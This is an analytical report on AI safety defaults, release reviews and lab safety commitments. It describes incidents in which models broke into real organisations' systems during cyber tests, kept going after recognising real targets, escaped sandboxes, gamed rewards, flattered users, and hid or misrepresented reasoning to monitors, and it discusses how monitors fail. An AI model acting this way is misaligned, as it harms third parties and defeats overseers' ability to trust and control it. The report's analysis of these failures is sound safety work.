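
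This change affects everyone who upgrades and loads a file in the usual way, including people who have never heard of the danger. Overriding the default takes one extra argument in the line of code that loads the file. When a file fails to load, the error message includes instructions for turning off the restriction and a warning that this is safe only for files from a trusted source. A hurried programmer may copy that fix. The program then loads every later file without the restriction, and usually nobody outside the project notices.

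In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that the safe option, restricted loading, also had a flaw: in versions before 2.6, an attacker could make a file run code even with it on. Programmers who had chosen this option early were therefore not fully protected. The safetensors file format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them.

Another default controls who can reach a running model. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, accepts connections only from the same computer unless the user changes the setting, and it doesn't require a password. This is safe until a developer sets Ollama to accept outside connections so they can use the model from a second machine. Ollama's official container image accepts outside connections by default, because a container has to accept connections from outside itself. If a developer opens the container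 to the network without a firewall, strangers can use the model.

Agent connectors carry a greater risk because they let an agent use other systems, such as a database or a calendar. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The 2025 versions left login optional, so each connector's author decided whether to require it. If the invoicing company put a connector to its customer records on the internet without a login, anyone who found it could read the records without going through the agent.

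Security researchers and attackers can both find such servers by scanning the internet for ones that answer without a password, so an opt-out is visible to the people most likely to exploit it. The number of open servers doesn't by itself show whether the default works, because the scans don't count the people who run the software safely. Some of the open servers may also be traps that researchers set for attackers. A better test would compare installations made with the ordinary program and with the container image, because the two start with different network settings.

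## Case reports of release reviews and test environments at AI companies

Before a company offers a model through an API or publishes its weights, it must decide that the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make this decision under frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards required for models that have them. Outsiders can't run experiments on these reviews, so most of what the public knows comes from the companies' own accounts of particular cases. The companies wrote the most detailed of these after something had gone wrong.

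### How a release review works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

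OpenAI first ran automated tests of whether Astra, a model it released in September 2026, could find and exploit security flaws. Astra got a perfect score on one test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tried the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

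According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The leaders who can overrule the group therefore also run the business that gains from the release. They have room for judgement because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase with no numerical threshold.

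The current version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic tests each model and, every few months, publishes a Risk Report on all its models. A senior executive, the responsible scaling officer, oversees the policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, that officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause.

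Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. The September 2025 version of its framework required a review of the safety evidence before the external launch of a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the published summary for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels for automating AI research as not reached.

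All three companies decide for themselves whether to release the models they build. Outsiders can comment but can't stop a release.

### GPT-4o: a warning that good test results outweighed

Smaller updates get a lighter review. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff saw the problem clearly by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

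OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the review. Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it. The company weighed the testers' vague doubts against the good test results and decided to launch.

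The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that users like, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the answers, so a flattering model would do well on both. A larger test would probably have made the case for launching look even stronger.

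The review also included few tests that could block a launch, and those mostly measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help. OpenAI tested for other faults, such as making things up or deceiving the user, but used those results mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is subjective and the A/B results are good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

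Letting a tester's hunch block a launch can delay harmless updates, and this case doesn't establish how often that would happen. OpenAI describes one occasion when testers' doubts were justified, but doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, the new rule will either delay many harmless ones or lose its force as managers learn to discount it.

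### Grok: a change that skipped review

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reviews changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before it answers anyone. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

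In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

The change at xAI never reached a reviewer, so a better reviewer would have made no difference. The company's promise of further checks implies that an employee could put a new prompt into use without approval, so review depended on employees choosing to ask for it. Like Amazon before its outage of 5 March 2026, xAI needed a release system that blocks any change without a recorded approval.

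Publishing the prompts is a weaker fix because outsiders can spot a bad instruction only after it is live, and they cannot confirm that the published text matches what Grok is running.

This was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change, after an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic content, a task force asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The July episode doesn't prove that the checks were missing, since someone may have reviewed and approved that change.

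### Test environments with an open connection

The tests that inform a release review can be dangerous. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, a company gives it practice targets and turns off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Only the isolation of the test environment then keeps the model from reaching real computers.

In July 2026 Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had not been isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that ran the environments. Claude got into the real systems of three organisations.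 Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

The intrusions described in Anthropic's July report went unnoticed for months. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By the time of the report, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

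Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had believed that everything it found was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. An internal research model did stop when it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns it kept going.

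*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a Meta model got onto the internet and into another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test environment. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, and the Indian Express reported that there were three such companies.

### Would stronger isolation have prevented these incidents?

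Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is very likely, but a single mistake was enough to defeat that plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's own computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, but the tests ran on a partner's machines, which that default didn't cover.

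To prevent accidental internet access, a test environment needs a block outside it, where a wrong setting inside can't undo it. It also needs an automatic check that tries to reach the internet before each run and cancels the run if it succeeds. If, to use invented numbers, one environment in 200 has an open connection by mistake and the check misses one open connection in 50, the check cuts the share of environments that run with an open connection from one in 200 to one in 10,000. Anthropic now asks its partners for much of this. Their environments should have no internet access by default, except a connection to the model, and partners should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

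| Case | Why the model could reach the internet | Would enforced isolation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | A misconfigured environment at a testing company | Very likely |
| Meta | A misconfigured environment at a testing company | Very likely |
| UK AI Security Institute, test of Claude Mythos 5 | The testers had deliberately given it access | Only if they had run the test offline |
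| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | The models escaped a sealed environment through an unknown flaw | Not by itself |

The last two rows show the limits of isolation. Some tests need the internet to be realistic, and a sufficiently capable model may find a way out of a correctly configured environment. The government institute's test and the OpenAI case both needed a safeguard that monitors the model's actions.

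Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it examined in depth. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, though that classifier would still have missed one incident.

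### What a reviewer would have had to notice

The instructions stated that there was no internet access, so a reviewer who read only the instructions would have found nothing alarming. The reviewer would have had to compare that statement with the network logs. The design of the exercises also contained clues. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and none of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise. In some runs Claude couldn't reach its intended target, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere.

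A person was very unlikely to find the incidents by reading because there were so many records. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person almost 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic generally used automated tools to review only a sample of test records after the fact. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs.

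Anthropic used AI to search for incidents and found three within a day, but only after it knew what to look for. That search missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection by Claude, and found no further cases as serious.

People can also overrule a correct warning. Anthropic runs automated monitors over the environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The monitors look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, because such tasks can teach it to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for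 repair.

Safeguards on released products can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and then revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's pre-release behavioural tests gave no warning either. None had included both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. In a test Anthropic has since built with both features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside the test.

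### Releases that companies delayed

Case reports like these explain how a safeguard fails, but they rarely show how often. Suppose Company A and Company B each review 50 releases. A's reviewers stop ten of 11 harmful releases, while B's reviewers stop nothing and miss the only harmful release they see. If each company publishes an account of its one failure, the public can't tell from those accounts how many harmful releases either company's reviewers caught.

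Anthropic's search comes closer to giving a rate because the company counted the runs it searched. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to an intrusion. But the July report doesn't give the number of runs in which the connection was open. The intrusion rate among those runs would be alarming if there were only a hundred of them, but low if they made up most of the total.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for more safety tests, then published it that August. The delay shows that a review gate can hold back a release, at least temporarily. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) cites the reason for caution given by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that nobody can take back a model's weights after publication. OpenAI had been able to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days because that model ran on its own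 servers.

The best-documented delay is that of OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and on 1 September judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

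OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also sets out a new rule for uncertain cases. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gate has a safe default, because work should stop if the teams can't reach a conclusion. The monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.

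Anthropic has reported that it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. These are all delays rather than cancelled releases. A company that abandons a model has little reason to announce it, so the lack of published cancellations is weak evidence that reviewers never cause one.

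### Outside checks on the reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now reviews some of Anthropic's judgements and sees unpublished versions of the company's Risk Reports. In May 2026, it published an original and an updated review of the February report's section on risks from automated research (METR, 2026). The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

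In the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the number in its policy's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

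METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. The two therefore disagree about whether the early warning should have been triggered, which matters because such a warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

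According to Brinsa, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic's models were gaining ability on clearly defined tasks at about double their earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. That range is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled, so a company has to choose which to assume. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical as soon as it couldn't rule that out, while Anthropic told the public that its speedup was still below two times. The two thresholds cover different dangers, but a cautious policy would have the same default for both.

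In November, Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued that the company already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based more on what it expects from future models than on what it has observed.

METR's conclusions are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR still controlled its methods and conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. The timing also limits the review's value, because the assessment came out in November and covered models that Anthropic already had in July.

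Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside organizations more access. METR is also investigating the cybersecurity incidents, under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. In November OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

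### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They reported that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

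Interviews with two dozen people who agreed to talk to a reporter can't show how common this view is at companies with thousands of staff, but these people know things that outsiders can't check. They told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. This matters for the reviews because OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on that reasoning, and one of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted a false account from Mythos 5.

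Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models inside the company. That would avoid the release review, but the cybersecurity incidents happened during tests that Anthropic runs before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

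OpenAI has begun to move its review gate earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

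## How competition changes defaults and gates

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, fear that profit will come before safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his complaint that both care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. If he is right, a company may drop an effective safeguard because a rival doesn't use it.

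A user who opts out of a safeguard changes only one account, so when a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, the rest kept some protection. When a vendor turns a safeguard off by default, the change reaches everyone who never chose a setting, as happened when Google switched off the adjustable filters on its newer Gemini models. Few of those users will turn the safeguard back on. The vendor can also drop a review gate, which users may never have known about.

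### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar products with the same safeguard. A company that loosens its safeguard makes its product faster or more convenient and gains *g* at the expense of a rival that keeps its own. If both loosen, neither gains on the other. Each company that loosens also takes an expected loss *c*, from harms such as lawsuits and lost customers after an accident.

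With *g* = 10 and *c* = 4, the results are as follows, with company A's first in each pair:

| | B keeps the safeguard | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 0, 0 | −10, +6 |
| **A loosens it** | +6, −10 | −4, −4 |

A does better by loosening its safeguard whether B keeps its own (6 against 0) or loosens it (−4 against −10). B faces the same choice, so both loosen and get −4, although each would have gotten 0 if both had kept their safeguards.

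Now let *g* be 3 and leave *c* at 4. A company that loosens alone ends at −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by keeping the safeguard. If its rival has already loosened, loosening too gives −4, while keeping the safeguard gives −3. Both companies therefore keep it. Each company loosens if *g* is greater than *c* and keeps the safeguard if *g* is smaller, so the dilemma disappears when the safeguard slows a company only a little.

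But *c* covers only the harm that falls on the company. Suppose loosening does 8 units of harm, half of it to customers and strangers. The company counts only 4, so it will loosen for a gain of 5 even though the total harm is 8. The game also leaves out any benefit users may get from a looser product.

Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose two companies each expect about ten more releases, with no fixed last one, and each will loosen its safeguards for good once it sees the other do so. With the first set of numbers, a company that loosens alone gains 6 on each release until its rival notices, then loses 4 on each of the rest. If the rival notices after two releases, the total is 12 − 32, or −20. If the rival takes six releases to notice, the total is 36 − 16, or +20. The company breaks even if the rival takes four. Safeguards are therefore easier to keep in place when rivals can see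 them.

### When the safe setting is also the fast one

Claude Code's auto mode suggests that a safer product need not be slower. In Anthropic's test, it stopped more dangerous commands than the old prompts did. Anthropic also says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Android's developers had a similar experience with Rust, which seems to be both safer than C++ and quicker to work in.

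The 25% figure is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison, and the people who first adopted auto mode may already have been the most productive. Some of the other users were probably in bypass mode, so the figure doesn't cleanly compare auto mode with manual approval. Pull requests are also a poor measure of useful work, since someone can split one change into three.

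The more important comparison for the game is between auto mode and no safeguard at all. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison, but dropping the check probably gains little speed. At the error rate Anthropic measured in March, the check wrongly stops about one ordinary action in 250, whereas the old prompts interrupted users dozens of times a day. For a rival trying to attract Claude Code's users by asking them less often, *g* was large before auto mode and is much smaller now.

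The check also uses computing power, which subscribers paid for until August 2026. Those who chose bypass mode got faster work and a lower bill. When Anthropic stopped charging, it removed the financial reason to opt out but took on a cost that a careless competitor can avoid. Anthropic can recover that cost only if customers prefer the safer product. To persuade them, it compared Claude's resistance to prompt injection with the much worse figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement. Competition can therefore push a vendor to tighten a default when buyers can compare the results.

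A company can't make every safeguard fast in this way. Engineers can speed up a check or run a review alongside other work, but keeping a promise to stop training means losing time, which puts the company at a greater disadvantage as rivals get closer.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework addresses this pressure. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

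OpenAI's announcement of the update still had this wording in June 2026, though a later revision may word the clause differently.

The best argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. If nine in ten of the criminals whom OpenAI refuses would get that help from a rival, OpenAI's refusals stop only a tenth of the harm they would otherwise stop, while its honest customers still have legitimate requests wrongly refused just as often. The argument is weaker if criminals don't know about the rival, or if the rival later starts refusing them too.

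Every company can also use this argument in turn. After two developers have loosened their safeguards, each can truthfully argue that tightening alone would prevent little harm, so neither has a reason to go first. A company can satisfy the fourth condition by staying slightly stricter than the most careless developer in the market, however careless that developer becomes.

Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, but it has to announce any use of the clause. The announcement makes this better than a quiet exception, because rivals and the public would know the requirements had changed and could argue about whether they should have.

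### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

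Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reports that an executive said, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

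Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic thought some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the top levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

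Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These cover "highly capable" models, mainly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
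| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to loosen safeguards is greatest. The second case in which it does promise to delay is hard to establish, because it requires strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If there were five, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping strong safeguards, all five would do so only about 59% of the time. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

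If later versions of the policy kept these terms, the commitments may already matter, since Anthropic now says it has met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But the commitments would probably not require a delay, because OpenAI is either close behind or ahead.

Version 3.0 also added obligations, including the Risk Reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models already pose much of the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic has therefore replaced a promise to stop with more disclosure and higher-level approval. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and it paused some training after the July security incidents. But rivals and regulators can't plan around the possibility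 of a pause as they could around a promise.

### What the critics say

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reports in the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that no company's safety commitments are worth much. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that the policy concentrated from the start on distant catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products. In her view, Anthropic has now dropped a "veneer of safety".

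The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, worries about the effect on other companies. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies another reason to loosen them. In November 2026 the Center organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

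The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not that the change made an accident more likely. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and they may have had different reasons for signing.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which gives the critics some support. If its example helped persuade them to tighten their safeguards, its retreat could help persuade them to loosen them. Anthropic can reply that a company likely to break a pledge under pressure does less damage by withdrawing it openly beforehand. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but it doesn't address the Center's worry.

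Other commitments have weakened too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed company-wide bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Whether these reversals make the world less safe is a political question as well as a technical one. In the same index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but rankings are relative, so Meta could have risen partly because others got worse.

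The French developer Mistral, one of the lowest-ranked companies, rejects the index's method. It argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose business users can build in the safeguards they need.

### Do gates erode faster than defaults?

| | Default in a product | Review gate before a release |
|---|---|---|
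| Who can see it loosen | Anyone who installs the product or reads its documentation | Mostly staff, unless the company or an outside reviewer reports it |
| Cost each time | Computing power, and an occasional false block | Days or weeks of delay |
| Who can change it | A product team, for everyone in one update | Senior leaders can change the written rule; approvers can weaken it simply by approving more easily |

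Google took a little over two years to go from filtering by default to leaving the filters off by default on its newer models. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about as long. These two public cases are far too few to estimate how quickly companies loosen their safeguards.

The arguments for expecting gates to erode faster than defaults are stronger than the evidence from the dates. A gate delays every release, when the company is least able to wait, while a good default may take almost no effort to keep once someone has built it. Approvers can also weaken a gate without anyone changing the rules, as they seem to do when they approve AI-written code without comment. However, a single product update can remove a default for millions of people overnight. A vendor can also weaken a default less visibly by making the model behind auto mode more permissive, because the setting keeps its name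 and users see only that fewer actions are blocked.

Competition makes review gates harder to inspect because companies withhold evidence that could help rivals, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of its research. Other companies therefore have to take some of Anthropic's safeguards on trust, and the game suggests that distrust makes loosening gates more attractive.

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its gates while it was losing ground. It slowed its frontier training in August 2026 and, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, shifted resources towards safety. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion.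 Some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that it was falling behind.

The most likely explanation is that *c* had risen. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, so another accident no longer seemed remote. Liu also quotes sceptics who suspect marketing or point out that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Still, OpenAI gave up training time and committed extra computing power to monitoring, which is more than a publicity exercise would probably require.

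### Rules that bind every company

A rule that binds all competitors changes their payoffs directly. If nobody may loosen a safeguard, nobody can take *g* from a rival that keeps its own, and a fine or a liability law raises *c* for anyone who tries to loosen one anyway.

The least binding form of coordination between companies is a joint promise. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord can help companies that want to cooperate but fear doing so alone, but it does little to restrain a company that prefers to loosen its controls. According to Open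 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a secure-by-default configuration and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027, and companies that break the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

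The Act fits the distinction between the two kinds of opt-out well, because it stops a vendor from shipping an insecure default to everyone but lets each user change the setting. It probably covers a coding agent that people install on their computers, but may not cover a model sold purely as an online service. The Act doesn't specify what a secure default is for an agent. One company could argue for a sandbox, another for an automated check and a third for constant prompts, which would protect people least, on the evidence from Claude Code. Regulators and standards bodies would have to decide, and update their answer as agents change.

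In the United States, the main proposals concern gates. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three bills that have not become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
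- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government approval would take the decision away from executives who gain from the release and keep rivals from getting ahead by skipping the review. But it would not guarantee a careful review. The British boards that approved over 90% of major changes were also formal and compulsory, and a regulator short of experts could end up approving whatever companies submit. Liability leaves the company in charge but makes it pay for harm that now falls on strangers. This matters most where the company's own *c* is far below the total.

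A national law also applies only within a country's borders. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and xAI in the United States. American companies could still argue that strict domestic rules help careless competitors abroad.

### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies themselves agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would stop cautious companies from being left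 behind. OpenAI says a pause in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost".

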